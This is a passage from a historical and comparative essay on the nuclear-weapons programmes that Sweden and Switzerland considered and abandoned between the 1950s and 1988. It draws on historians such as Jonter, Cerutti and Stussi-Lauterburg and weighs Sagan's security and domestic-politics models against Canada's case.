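In 1961 Erlander told Undén that he now believed nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and other countries less secure. He and Undén decided that Sweden should work for disarmament instead of adapting its defences to each new weapon. In public, the government still kept to its policy of freedom of action.

Undén had been moving in this direction for years. In January 1957, when Sweden took a seat on the UN Security Council, it proposed a halt to nuclear testing. In 1961 he asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat who had just served as ambassador to India, to work out what Sweden could do. That October he proposed at the United Nations that countries without nuclear weapons form a "non-nuclear club" and promise not to make or acquire them, or store them for others. The General Assembly passed a resolution based on his plan on 4 December.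 In its own reply, Sweden kept the option of building nuclear weapons but offered to give it up and join a nuclear-free zone in Europe if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing.

Washington encouraged the change. In June 1961 a Swedish diplomat at the United Nations reported that the Americans were thinking of offering Sweden a place on an enlarged disarmament committee in Geneva. According to Jonter, the Americans thought Sweden would be more likely to give up the bomb if it took part in the negotiations and had some hope of success. Sweden joined the committee in March 1962. Myrdal led its delegation, which included Jan Prawitz, a researcher at FOA. Knowledge that the institute had gathered for a possible bomb helped Sweden propose ways of monitoring nuclear tests.

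The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground, so Sweden could join it without formally giving up its freedom of action. The armed forces were uneasy about such commitments. In August 1963 General Almgren advised parliament's foreign affairs committee against signing the treaty, because staying out would best protect Sweden's freedom to choose. The new Conservative leader, Gunnar Heckscher, largely sided with the government, but his party still insisted that autumn that Sweden should not rule out the bomb, in case the world became more dangerous.

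Myrdal and Torsten Nilsson, who had succeeded Undén as foreign minister, then used Sweden's technical ability as an argument in the talks on a non-proliferation treaty. Nilsson told parliament in 1966 that if Sweden accepted limits, the great powers would also have to limit their nuclear forces. Myrdal asked in Geneva why, if there was an eleventh commandment against having nuclear weapons, it should apply only to some countries. They wanted the treaty to come with a complete test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Jonter calls this a double strategy, because Sweden argued for disarmament while keeping the ability to build a bomb, which gave its arguments more weight.

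In place of Sweden's package, the superpowers accepted only an undertaking, in Article VI of the NPT, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Jonter considers this article an important reason why a sceptical Sweden signed. Sweden gained little from the bargaining, which suggests that by then it needed little persuading. Its most effective threat would have been to refuse to sign, but few Swedish politicians still wanted the weapon that refusing would have kept available.

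### The refusal of 1966

The defence command stopped asking for nuclear weapons in 1965. In his report that year the Supreme Commander called the decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research. By then AB Atomenergi was clearly designing its civilian programme without regard to military needs, so Sweden would soon lose its freedom of action unless the armed forces made their own preparations. The service chiefs wanted to define the policy more precisely, plan the necessary plants and store heavy water and uranium, at a cost of 50 million kronor.

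FOA drew up a research plan to match and applied for 6 million kronor. In its 1966 budget the government granted 3 million, for studies of long-term defence planning and other subjects, and refused the rest, and Parliament agreed. Jonter dates the real end of Sweden's bomb plans to this decision, two years before the NPT. AB Atomenergi did not build the plutonium separation plant for which it had bought land on the west coast. Its uranium works at Ranstad began trial operation in 1965 but never became the large producer the company had planned.

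Ministers said "not yet" in 1956, 1958 and 1959, and in 1966 they declined to pay for keeping the choice open. The refusal was an ordinary budget item, and the government did not present it as a choice about the bomb. At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA's staff were already treating freedom of action as obsolete. Cole stresses in a later study, *Atomic Bombast*, that decisions about nuclear weapons tend to come in several parts and for several kinds of reason, and Sweden fits that description.

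### What Sweden still lacked in 1968

By 1968 FOA knew in principle how to make a nuclear weapon. Sweden had uranium ore, a working heavy-water reactor at Ågesta and a second under construction at Marviken, which never went into operation. It lacked a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel and enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. A few years earlier, planners had counted 50 tonnes of such heavy water in the country and needed another 50. Aircraft engineers had plans for Swedish-made planes to deliver the weapons but had not finished the technical work.

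Between 1960 and 1967, FOA handled about 600 grams of plutonium borrowed from another European country. That was less than a tenth of the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

| Estimate | Assumption | First weapons |
|---|---|---|
| FOA, 1955 | Work starts at once | 1963–1965 |
| FOA, 1958 | Approval by July 1959 | Prototype in 1966 |
| Nuclear device group, 1962 | Plutonium from the civilian programme | 1972 |
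| Supreme Commander's staff, 1965 | A reactor built for weapons | 5½ years after a decision |

Ten years of research had shortened the expected wait for a weapon from eight or ten years to five and a half. Larsson claimed that Sweden could have produced a weapon within six months of a decision in 1965. Jonter rightly dismisses this, because the separation plant did not exist. His own 2001 estimate, that Sweden could probably have produced its first weapon within two years, is also hard to accept, because a military working party had estimated in 1961 that the plant alone would take four years. Jonter has since written that a programme on the planned scale would have needed several years. In June 1963 the CIA estimated two to three years from a decision to a first test, which also looks too short beside Swedish calculations of the same year that allowed seven years from a decision to production.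 The Swedish calculations covered a series of weapons rather than a single test, but Sweden would have needed the separation plant for either.

### Signing the treaty and closing the laboratory

On 22 May 1968 the government presented a defence bill stating that nuclear weapons were contrary to Sweden's interests, though it could change its position if such weapons became normal equipment for small states. No member of parliament argued for a Swedish bomb in the debate that followed. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons.

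Parliament debated ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1969. Hans Lindblad, a Liberal, proposed that Sweden leave the treaty if the nuclear powers had shown no clear will to disarm by the first review conference, five years after the treaty took effect. The Moderates, formerly the Conservatives, put forward a similar motion. Parliament rejected both, and Sweden ratified the treaty on 9 January 1970.

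Sweden was slower to accept full inspection. Since 1960 American inspectors had checked material supplied by the United States, and in the mid-1960s they also began visiting FOA's plutonium laboratory at Ursvik. The IAEA in effect took over from them in 1972, but Sweden did not accept its complete safeguards until January 1975. The government blamed long negotiations between the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Jonter raises the possibility that Sweden was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons. That seems unlikely, since FOA had closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972.

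FOA closed down its nuclear weapons work gradually. From 1968 it moved staff and equipment to materials research, and in 1970 it turned its nuclear chemistry department into a materials department. By the middle of 1972 it had shut down the plutonium work at Ursvik and cleaned the laboratories, which the national radiation protection institute then inspected. FOA kept two grams of plutonium and seven kilograms of heavy water for research. It later sent the plutonium to the physics department at Uppsala University and poured the heavy water down the drain. Research on protection continued on a smaller scale, and many of the scientists began to work on disarmament. FOA's programme for 1972/73 included the new task of giving technical advice to Sweden's disarmament negotiators.

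## Switzerland, 1957–1988: voters refused a ban, and the programme still ended

Sweden stopped paying for its nuclear option after most Swedes had turned against a bomb. In 1962 and 1963, by contrast, Swiss voters rejected two proposals to restrict their government's power to acquire nuclear weapons, both by wide margins. The programme still shrank, and a year after the second vote the government allowed the army only one specialist to work on it.

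### The declaration of July 1958

In March 1957 Montmollin, the Chief of the General Staff, convened a secret commission with eight other members, whom he forbade to discuss the work with anyone he had not approved. The commission finished its study that autumn, and the defence department sent it to the Federal Council on 31 May 1958. All the members thought the army needed nuclear weapons. The study was about how Switzerland might manufacture them, but according to Cerutti it covered only the military and political questions. No official study dealt with the science until 1963.

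Some officers wanted to be able to strike enemy territory as well as stop an invader at the border. On 29 November 1957 Etienne Primault, who commanded the air force, told the defence commission that with an aircraft like the French Mirage, able to reach Moscow with atomic bombs, he could imagine using such bombs on enemy territory. The enemy would then know that it risked being bombed at home, and not only after crossing the Rhine. Jean Rossel, a physics professor at Neuchâtel who opposed the project, called the distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons a deception. Primault's remark suggests that Rossel was right, at least about what some of the officers had in mind.

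By then the debate had moved from secret meetings into public. On 18 May 1958 Fritz Giovanoli, a Social Democratic member of parliament, helped found a movement for a complete ban. On 10 June, 35 Social Democrats and trade unionists publicly opposed him. Later that month 53 Geneva pastors and professors warned the authorities against acquiring the bomb. The government banned an international meeting planned for Basel on 5 July, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the theologian Karl Barth were due to attend.

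The diary of the justice minister, Markus Feldmann, shows how the government came to state its position. At a meeting on 27 June the president proposed discussing nuclear weapons after the summer holidays. Feldmann refused to wait because he wanted to be able to ask opponents of the bomb whether they were for national defence, yes or no. Chaudet, the defence minister, complained that he had been asking for a meeting on the subject for four months. His colleagues told him to draft a statement.

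In a statement published on 11 July 1958, the Federal Council said that the army must have the most effective weapons to preserve Swiss independence and protect Swiss neutrality, and added, "This includes nuclear weapons." The Council instructed the defence department to continue its studies and report in due course.

Many readers took this for a decision to buy or build the bomb. Three days later the Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan told the Swiss ambassador in Moscow that it was the end of Swiss neutrality. When the Soviet news agency TASS repeated the charge in August, the government replied that it had only laid down a principle and had not made a final decision to acquire nuclear weapons. Cerutti thinks ministers had not noticed how ambiguous their text was or considered how foreign governments would read it. This is plausible, since they wrote the statement in two weeks to settle a domestic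 argument.

On 7 October 1958 Bindschedler, the foreign ministry lawyer on the commission, gave the Swedish ambassador a private note of explanation. Switzerland would equip its army with nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. Until then, he wrote, the problem did not arise. Stussi-Lauterburg cites the note as proof that the government had no intention of making Switzerland the fourth nuclear power.

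The note is good evidence of what the foreign ministry wanted other governments to believe, but weaker evidence of a settled policy, since about a year earlier Bindschedler had helped write a study that recommended the weapons. The government's next step was nonetheless consistent with the note. On 23 December 1958 ministers secretly ordered the defence department to study buying nuclear weapons abroad or making them at home, and to step up the search for uranium in Switzerland. Any inquiries abroad had to respect neutrality and involve the foreign ministry.

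### France's test and the refusal of 1960

Bindschedler's condition was met sixteen months after he wrote it down, when France tested a bomb on 13 February 1960 and ended the three-power monopoly.

The General Staff acted on this within weeks. On 14 March its new chief, Jakob Annasohn, proposed sounding out foreign governments, and a week later Chaudet put a plan to the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre. Switzerland would tell the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that it was interested in buying nuclear weapons on strictly commercial terms. It would tell France the same and offer to share the cost of French tests if the Swiss could take part. It would also offer Sweden money for research and testing.

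Petitpierre answered so sharply that he later sent a milder version. He wrote that foreigners would ridicule the Swiss for imitating France, and that voters at home would accuse the government of trying to pre-empt two popular initiatives on nuclear weapons that were awaiting a vote. He expected all three established powers to refuse, and thought the only worse outcome would be for the Soviet Union alone to accept in order to embarrass Switzerland.

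On 5 April 1960 the Federal Council sided with Petitpierre. It forbade the soundings and ruled that any later approach to a foreign government would need a new decision by the whole cabinet. Petitpierre did not object to further study or to staying in touch with Sweden.

The government's membership had changed since 1958. Feldmann had died, and in December 1959 two Social Democrats, Willy Spühler and Hans Peter Tschudi, had joined the seven-member council. Cerutti thinks this helped make the refusal possible. That may be right, but Petitpierre had energetically supported Feldmann's call for a public declaration two years before. He could favour a Swiss bomb in principle while opposing the first practical step towards one.

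Ministers kept postponing a decision on the bomb, and they kept changing the event that would make it urgent. In 1958 it was the end of the American, Soviet and British monopoly. By 1966, when France and China also had nuclear weapons, the government stated in its defence policy that only a further spread of such weapons would force Switzerland to decide. In the 1970s and 1980s, planners were thinking of a German bomb combined with the collapse of the NPT.

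### The votes of 1962 and 1963

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting enough signatures. The change passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states, accept it. The movement Giovanoli had helped to found collected 72,807 valid signatures for an article banning the manufacture, import, transport, storage and use of nuclear weapons on Swiss territory.

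The Social Democrats were split over the ban, so they launched a milder initiative of their own to require a popular vote on any decision to give the army nuclear weapons.

The government opposed both. Against the ban, it argued that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker and were compatible with international law, ethics and neutrality. It did not think they would put Swiss civilians in much more danger than a conventional war would. Supporters of the ban called nuclear defence collective suicide, and thought a bomb would make a small country a target. According to Bolliger's *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (2010), only the communist Party of Labour and the Swiss Peace Council supported the ban nationally. The Social Democratic party recommended a no vote, but its branches in the mainly French-speaking cantons and in Italian-speaking Ticino recommended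 a yes.

The campaigners found support in an old statement by a member of the government. In October 1946 Friedrich Wahlen, then a member of the upper house, had told parliament that every atomic bomb on Swiss soil would be a magnet for surprise attacks. By 1961 he was foreign minister. He told a parliamentary committee that he still thought the statement had been right for its time, but that small tactical weapons had since changed the question and the country should not restrict its options.

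| | Ban on nuclear weapons, 1 April 1962 | Compulsory vote before acquisition, 26 May 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 286,895 (34.8%) | 274,061 (37.8%) |
| No | 537,138 (65.2%) | 451,238 (62.2%) |
| Turnout | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Cantons in favour, of 22 | 4 | 4½ |

The totals are from the official returns in the Conseil fédéral suisse's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1962) and *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1963). Stussi-Lauterburg's figures match them. The half canton in 1963 was the city of Basel, one of six Swiss cantons that count as halves.

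Neuchâtel, Vaud, Geneva and Ticino voted yes both times. In Neuchâtel more than 70 per cent supported the ban, while in parts of central Switzerland fewer than 20 per cent did. Swiss women could not vote in federal ballots until 1971, whereas in Sweden the Social Democratic women's federation had led the opposition to nuclear weapons.

Neither ballot was a vote on whether Switzerland should have a bomb. Opponents of the ban called it premature, so a man who wanted to wait and see could vote no without wanting the weapon. In 1963 the argument was largely about who should decide. In a supplementary report of November 1962, the government told parliament that a popular vote would take place in a "passionate atmosphere" and might force it to reveal military secrets. The Social Democrats replied that citizens who voted on minor matters should also vote on this one. But the party campaigned for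 its own proposal without much enthusiasm, especially in German-speaking Switzerland (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*).

The votes still had an effect. Stussi-Lauterburg regards the first as a signal that started a period of intensive work. Cerutti agrees that the results encouraged the officers, and says they practically obliged the government to keep the option open. Both votes also came at tense times, the first less than eight months after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall and the second seven months after the Cuban missile crisis.

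Neither result made the government more eager to act. In August 1963 it had to decide whether to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Chaudet fought hard against joining, arguing that it would align Switzerland with the three powers that had negotiated the treaty and against France and China, which rejected it. Bindschedler also advised staying out. Wahlen replied that the treaty left Switzerland free to arm itself, that neutral Sweden had already signed, and that refusing would isolate the country. On 23 August the majority agreed with Wahlen and announced that Switzerland remained free to decide on nuclear weapons of its own.

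### The report of November 1963

Meanwhile, on 4 April 1963, the army's General Staff asked three physicists whether a Swiss bomb was feasible. They were Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser, the government's delegate for atomic energy. They worked as volunteers on top of their normal jobs and delivered a 58-page report on 15 November. Officials called it the MAP report, from the German for "possibilities of making our own nuclear weapons".

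The physicists thought a bomb was possible but saw serious obstacles. Switzerland had too few qualified specialists. It also had nowhere obvious to test a weapon, whereas Sweden had large empty areas in the north and access to the sea. In April 1964 Eugen Studer, the General Staff's head of planning, signed a paper proposing tests in underground caverns, in a region where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres.

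They estimated that weapons from enriched uranium would cost about 720 million francs over 35 years, and weapons from plutonium 2,100 million over 27 years. Neither figure included aircraft or missiles. They concluded that Switzerland could probably afford the programme, since it would cost no more than 200 million francs a year even during the heaviest construction.

Stussi-Lauterburg attributes these sums to a calculation by Studer's office on 28 November. Cerutti shows, with page numbers, that they were already in the physicists' report two weeks earlier. 28 November was the date of a meeting where Annasohn discussed the report with three ministers.

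The lower estimate looks too low. At the exchange rate of the time, 720 million francs was about $165 million. By the CIA's figures of the same year, that was roughly enough to reach a first test, but the Swiss planned a first stage of 50 aircraft bombs. FOA had chosen plutonium because enrichment was too expensive, while the Swiss experts estimated that enrichment would be almost three times cheaper than plutonium. They were probably relying on centrifuges, machines that separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning it as a gas. In 1964 Annasohn was still asking for money to find out whether centrifuges would work for Switzerland.

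At the meeting on 28 November 1963 he told the ministers that making the weapons seemed technically possible and that the cost was not out of proportion, although it did not fit current budget plans. A firm answer would take three more years of study and about 20 million francs. He personally thought 50 bombs were too few to justify the investment.

Spühler, whose department handled energy, was against it. He called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense because it could attract the nuclear strikes it was meant to prevent. Even defensive weapons would bring dangers, he said, and the work would take young graduates away from industry. He said that if he had to decide that day whether to make nuclear weapons, he would say no. The ministers made no decision.

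### The Mirage affair

Switzerland had already chosen the aircraft that could carry the bombs. In April 1961 the Federal Council asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage III S fighters, a Swiss version of the plane Primault had praised in 1957.

Whether the government bought the Mirage for a nuclear role is disputed. Cerutti found no mention of nuclear weapons in the minutes of the meeting at which ministers chose it over the Swedish Draken, but he thinks the General Staff probably preferred it because it could carry them. Annasohn told the ministers in November 1963 that the planners had chosen their first stage of 50 bombs because the Mirage could deliver that type, which supports Cerutti's view.

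On 24 April 1964 the government told parliament that it needed another 576 million francs for the aircraft, which raised the original price by two-thirds. (Stussi-Lauterburg gives 576 million in his narrative but 567 million in his summary, apparently because two digits were transposed. Cerutti gives only "more than half a billion".) Members of parliament were furious and set up the modern Swiss state's first parliamentary commission of inquiry.

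On the same day, Annasohn applied to Chaudet for the 20 million francs. He wanted to spend three years looking for Swiss uranium, settling the question of centrifuges, and studying weapon technology and tests. The timing was very bad because, although the sum was less than 4 per cent of the Mirage overrun, it was to be the first instalment of another large military project with an uncertain price.

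Secrecy made the request even harder. Schmid, the physicist, complained that it was against his character to keep lying about the work, and wanted the government to explain it openly. Annasohn supported him in a letter to Chaudet in May, pointing out that preliminary studies did not commit anyone to acquiring the weapons, but nothing came of it.

On 5 June 1964 the Federal Council took note of the physicists' report and asked for further papers over the next three years, but paid for only one expert in the General Staff. It also repeated that the defence department needed its permission before approaching anyone abroad. The commission of inquiry reported on 1 September that "Parliament was indeed misled." Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft, and Primault and Annasohn left their posts. Chaudet stayed until 1966 with much less authority.

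The dates suggest that the affair mattered less to the nuclear project than the historians Cerutti consulted believe, all of whom treat it as a turning point. The cabinet made its decision in June, three months before the commission accused the government of misleading parliament, so the accusation cannot have caused the decision. Ministers had also been putting the army off for years. They had blocked the foreign soundings in 1960 and declined to act on the physicists' report in November 1963, when nobody outside the defence department was talking about an overrun. The affair did remove the project's strongest supporters and make it almost impossible to get any new military project through parliament. Without it, the army might well have received its 20 million francs, but it would still have had to win over a cabinet in which at least one member had already rejected the bomb itself.

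### Celio and the plan for 400 warheads

The cabinet never withdrew the 1958 declaration, so it remained government policy. In October 1965 ministers agreed that civilian uses of nuclear energy had clear priority. But on 28 January 1966 they let the General Staff continue technical studies, including work on uranium centrifuges and fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. They put the energy department in charge.

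Nello Celio became defence minister in January 1967 and asked his officials for a history of the subject. He was surprised to learn of the 1966 decision. In May he wrote to his colleagues that if the defence department did this work, outsiders would conclude that it wanted to develop atomic bombs. He wanted the department to keep out of it completely.

Stussi-Lauterburg describes a more cautious Celio. The planners had asked for a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff in five years, and Celio allowed two or three people. But he also thought it would be wrong to sign the future NPT, then under negotiation, without getting something in return. The two accounts are consistent if Celio did not want the bomb but saw some value in other governments being unsure of that. Swedish ministers were making a similar argument at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

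The planners continued regardless. In 1968 the General Staff's operations section drew up a programme for 400 warheads within 15 years. The warheads were for existing fighters, missile launchers and a guided missile that Switzerland had not yet bought. The section expected to spend 100 to 175 million francs a year and to use enriched uranium, which it still considered cheaper than plutonium.

| Plan | Material | Warheads | Cost in francs |
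|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists' report, 1963 | Enriched uranium | First stage of 50 bombs | 720 million over 35 years |
| Physicists' report, 1963 | Plutonium | First stage of 50 bombs | 2,100 million over 27 years |
| Operations section, 1968 | Enriched uranium | 400 | About 1,500–2,600 million over 15 years |

In 1968 the officers promised eight times as many warheads as in the first stage proposed in 1963, in less than half the time and for two to four times the money. Switzerland had done little in between that could explain the improvement. It had no enrichment plant or uranium mine, and its weapons research employed two or three people.

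In May 1968 Celio refused to set up the secret coordinating committee that the planners wanted. The Chief of the General Staff got the decision reviewed and won permission to proceed. On 1 July, the day the NPT opened for signature, Celio moved to the Finance Department, where he could still obstruct the project. In 1969 his officials refused to include 1.5 million francs for developing uranium centrifuges in the next year's budget.

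The reactor programme was failing too. On 21 January 1969, as operators started up the experimental power reactor at Lucens, in Vaud, a fuel element exploded and contaminated the reactor cavern. The clean-up took years (Wildi, *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*). Chaudet had written in 1956 that the military use of atomic energy in Switzerland depended on civilian progress, and Lucens was the most ambitious Swiss-designed reactor.

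### Signing and ratifying the NPT

Spühler, by then foreign minister, proposed on 20 August 1968 that Switzerland sign the NPT. That night the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, invaded Czechoslovakia, and the government postponed signing.

In May 1969 he argued for signing the treaty before the foreign affairs committees of both houses of parliament. He said the idea of a limited nuclear war, the only kind in which tactical weapons would be useful to Switzerland, did not stand up to examination. He also said that the inspections were tolerable and that the treaty left civilian nuclear energy alone. If Switzerland stayed out, other countries would ask, "Was wollen die Schweizer eigentlich mit ihrem Atom?" (what do the Swiss actually want with their atom?). He had also consulted the Swedes, who thought neutral countries had a duty to sign.

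Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 27 November 1969. The Swiss National Museum attributes this to pressure from the superpowers, but the evidence for that is weak. Stussi-Lauterburg found hints of American unease from 1961 onwards and believes Washington was alarmed to learn of the physicists' report. He thinks, however, that American efforts for a treaty were most probably not aimed at Switzerland in particular, and he cites no threat. Spühler worried that Switzerland would look suspicious and be isolated, a milder pressure than Sweden faced when it needed American missiles.

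Switzerland ratified the treaty on 9 March 1977, more than seven years after signing it. Cerutti blames the delay on the treaty's opponents in parliament, above all in the upper house, the Council of States. But the government did not ask parliament to approve the treaty until 30 October 1974, nearly five years after signing, so these opponents can account for only the last part of the delay. The upper house approved the treaty in 1976.

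### The working committee, 1969–1988

On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the defence department created a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, with a scientific advisory council. Its task was to keep Switzerland a "threshold state", the planners' term for a country that could build a bomb but has not. The NPT allows states to keep that capability. The planners wanted the government to be able to reconsider its decision if the treaty collapsed or West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.

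Most of what is known about the committee comes from Stussi-Lauterburg. He used army files that other historians could not yet fully consult, and Cerutti relies on him for this period. His figures are therefore harder to check than those for the 1950s and 1960s, but they indicate a very small operation. The committee met 27 times in almost 20 years. From 1970 to 1972 it spent 67,949.30 francs, including pay for two physicists who worked on the advisory council for part of that time. The Finance Department had just refused 22 times that amount for centrifuges.

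The committee probably had no threshold status to keep, because Switzerland had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. One of the committee's regular duties was to update a technical study of how Switzerland could become a threshold power. When Diorit, the heavy-water research reactor at Würenlingen, shut down in the 1970s, the Chief of the General Staff, Johann Jakob Vischer, saw no military harm in it, although specialists had gained relevant experience there. He preferred to concentrate on enrichment. He also remarked that he could not clearly see any will to become a threshold power, at least in the government.

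The advisory council dissolved after the upper house approved the NPT in 1976, but the committee continued under a revised order of 1977. A policy paper edited by Josef Feldmann, a senior officer on the General Staff, argued that Switzerland should take every step the NPT permitted to secure threshold status for the long term.

The committee gradually came to serve other purposes. It was a convenient sponsor for projects that did not involve building a bomb, such as protecting equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The defence department's procurement group, whose chief held a post created after the Mirage affair, steered discussion away from weapon technology. The group's members knew better than anyone else on the committee how hard it would be to acquire nuclear weapons.

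Over the years people also forgot what Switzerland had and what it had forbidden. The committee discussed several times how the country might buy and store natural uranium, and nobody mentioned that five and a half tonnes were lying at Wimmis. In August 1981 the government decided to end the secrecy about this stock and to place it under international inspection, apparently unaware that a magazine had revealed it in 1958. (Some plutonium stayed in the country until 2016.)

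In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for copies of the committee's studies, whose titles and authors he already knew. The technical secretary wanted to hand some of them over in exchange for German ones. Such contacts had required the cabinet's consent since 1960, but the secretary seems not to have known this. Stussi-Lauterburg could not tell from the files whether the exchange took place, but believes it would not have violated the NPT.

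On 31 December 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loës, asked the defence minister, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, to have the Federal Council confirm officially that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. Delamuraz was reserved, and in 1986 de Loës began to openly consider dissolving the committee. The next year a member of parliament, Paul Rechsteiner, asked whether the committee still existed and why. The government answered that it did, and that nobody had decided whether to extend it beyond 1988.

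The committee finally voted, unanimously with one abstention, to apply for its own dissolution. Arnold Koller, who had succeeded Delamuraz as defence minister, approved the request on 1 November 1988, and the committee's mandate ran out on 31 December.

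## How scholars explain the restraint, and how the explanations fit three countries

Canada, Sweden and Switzerland all decided against building nuclear weapons, but they reached that decision in different ways. Political scientists have several explanations for why countries that could build nuclear weapons don't.

For a long time most scholars held that a state builds nuclear weapons if it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in any other way, and otherwise does without them. The American political scientist Scott Sagan described this view as a near-consensus in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) and thought it dangerously inadequate. He set out three frameworks, which he called "models": security, domestic politics and norms.

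He also warned that scholars too often observe that a state decided against nuclear weapons, then work backwards to find the change abroad that "must" have made its government feel safe. It is just as tempting to do this with the other explanations, since almost any government that gave up the bomb had some opponents at home, some foreign pressure and a minister with doubts.

### Security and alliances

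The security model comes from neorealism, the theory that states have no authority above them and must see to their own safety. Under this model, a state whose rival gets nuclear weapons needs a nuclear deterrent too. A strong state can build its own, while a weaker one can rely on an ally's, though it can never be sure the ally will protect it. States therefore forgo nuclear weapons either because they face no grave threat or because they trust an ally to protect them.

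Canada fits this best. Sisto argued that Canada went without the bomb partly because its political and geographical closeness to the United States gave it a credible nuclear umbrella. The other reason was prestige, since Canadian governments saw doing without the bomb as a sign of independence from Washington. Sisto wanted to keep realism, but he thought the standard version didn't explain enough about what happens inside a single country, so he added how Canadian leaders understood their country's place in the world.

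The timing partly undermines the umbrella explanation, because Canada had settled on not building nuclear weapons several years before NATO existed. Geography partly resolves this problem, since the United States could hardly have ignored an attack on Canada even without a treaty. The security model also explains Canada's restraint in 1945 and 1946 without an umbrella, because the only country with the bomb was Canada's closest ally. American protection then explains why Canada did not reconsider after the Soviet test of 1949.

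Prestige is harder to accept as a cause. Canadian forces trained for about twenty years to fire American warheads, which conflicts with the idea that Canada wanted to show independence from Washington. Sisto is aware of the contradiction, and his list of Canada's involvement with nuclear weapons includes building parts of American weapons systems and letting allies test delivery vehicles on Canadian territory.

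Sweden and Switzerland are much harder for the security model to explain, because neither had an ally. Narang writes in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), a study of how countries pursue nuclear weapons, that a theory based only on security would predict a Swedish bomb. Only Finland lay between Sweden and the Soviet Union, which had plans to invade through northern Europe. The Swiss feared a Soviet advance from the Danube through their country to the Rhône.

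One possible answer is that the neutrals were less alone than they looked. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) discusses Sweden in a chapter called "Loose Allies and Proliferation". The label fits the secret military cooperation of the 1960s and the 1960 American policy paper on helping Sweden. But belief in American protection came too late to explain Erlander's first doubts or the agreement of three parties to wait. Switzerland seems to have had no comparable arrangement, although a Soviet army attacking it would very probably have been at war with NATO already.

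The political scientist T.V. Paul offers a better answer in *Power versus Prudence* (2000). Under his theory, prudential realism, a country's choice depends on the security of its region. Countries that are not great powers tend to do without nuclear weapons where conflict is low or moderate. Those that build them tend to be in long-running conflicts with a rival, as India and Pakistan are. Paul also stresses security interdependence, meaning that a country's safety depends on how its friends and enemies react to what it does, so building a bomb could leave it less safe.

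This fits both neutral countries. Each feared the Soviet Union, but neither had a long-running territorial dispute with it. Undén in Sweden and Spühler in Switzerland also argued, much as Paul does, that a bomb might draw an attack.

Paul's account explains less well when governments changed their minds. Europe became more dangerous between 1958 and 1962, with the crises over Berlin and Cuba, yet in those years Erlander turned against the bomb and the Swiss cabinet forbade its army to approach foreign suppliers. A fairly quiet region can explain why no government thought the matter urgent, but not why Erlander favoured a bomb in the early 1950s and opposed it in 1961.

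*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, defends the security model. It accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that security considerations lie behind them. The Swedish case partly supports this. Officers there cited the change in American strategy when they lost interest in the bomb, and Erlander told Undén that the bomb would make the country more vulnerable. But if any domestic dispute can be treated as indirectly about security, no country's history could be evidence against the theory.

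### Domestic politics

Sagan's second model focuses on the people inside a country who would gain from a bomb: the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters want the weapon. If they form a coalition strong enough to control the decision, a programme thrives. A foreign threat helps them make their case, but others in the country could respond to it differently.

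India is Sagan's main example. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, and the security model predicts that India would have started a crash programme or urgently sought a protector. India did neither. Prime Minister Shastri thought a bomb too expensive, at an estimated $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have fifty for less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and separation plants. The scientists got their test in 1974, from a government in serious trouble at home. By Sagan's account, the defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the test, and support for the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, rose by a third in the following month.

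Sagan admits that nobody has a good theory of when such coalitions form or win. This leaves a gap in explaining why they failed to form in Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, which had the scientists and the money.

In 1955 Sweden had the beginnings of a coalition. FOA, AB Atomenergi, the Supreme Commander and the Conservatives all had some interest in a bomb or in the plants it required. By 1965 the coalition had fallen apart. Narang treats Sweden as a clear example of the power of domestic politics. In his view, Sweden lacked only political agreement to go ahead, and Erlander made sure it never came.

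The Swedish public also turned against the bomb, but popular opposition cannot be the general explanation. Swiss voters twice refused to restrict the government, and Switzerland still did not build a bomb.

Sagan's model fits Switzerland better if applied to coalitions rather than voters. Only the General Staff persistently wanted the weapon. Industry wanted reactors it could sell, the energy minister was opposed, and the Finance Department refused even small sums. Without allies in the cabinet, the officers could win agreement in principle, as they did in 1958, but could not get a budget.

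Narang gives more weight to the Mirage affair. He writes that it mobilised opposition to the nuclear programme and led parliament to cut off its funding. But the cabinet had restricted the project before the inquiry reported, which counts against his account and against the historians who call the affair a turning point.

Canada fits the domestic model in a fairly trivial way, because no coalition for a bomb ever formed. The scientists at Chalk River had an interesting and well-funded civilian programme. The officers who wanted nuclear weapons could hope to get American ones without waiting for Canadian engineers, and after 1963 they had them. That may be why Sisto found no later attempt to reopen the question, although no officer in the records he cites gave this reason.

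### Supplier pressure

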